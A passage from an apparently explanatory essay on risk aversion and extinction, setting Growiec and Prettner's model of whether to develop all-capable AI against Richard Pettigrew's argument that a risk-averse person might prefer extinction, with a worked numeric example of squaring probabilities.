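Risk aversion often strengthens the case for preventing extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models the arrival of AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans, and that might bring great wealth or cause extinction. In the model, a planner acting for all of humanity with a realistic level of risk aversion would pay a lot to lower the chance of extinction, and would often prefer not to develop the AI if some of that risk remained. The planner might still develop it if the benefit of extra wealth had no upper limit, because the possible gains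 could then outweigh the loss of everyone's future.

In *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues instead that a risk-averse person may prefer extinction. If humanity survives, the future could contain vast numbers of people whose lives are miserable, which might be worse than extinction. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to that possibility.

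Suppose that extinction has a value of 0. If humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of a good future worth 10 and a 40% chance of a miserable one worth −10. The expected value of survival is 2, so survival is better. Squaring the 60% chance of the good future gives 36%, and the value of survival becomes

−10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8

which is worse than extinction. The result depends on the chance of a miserable future. If it were 20% instead of 40%, survival would be worth 2.8 after squaring.

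Pettigrew leaves open what to conclude from his argument, and he doesn't claim that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will think instead that something is wrong with adding up the value of all future lives, or with judging actions only by their consequences. In the count of deaths, squaring gave extinction 94% of the total because extinction was the worst case, but in Pettigrew's argument the worst case is a miserable future, which need not involve any deaths from AI.
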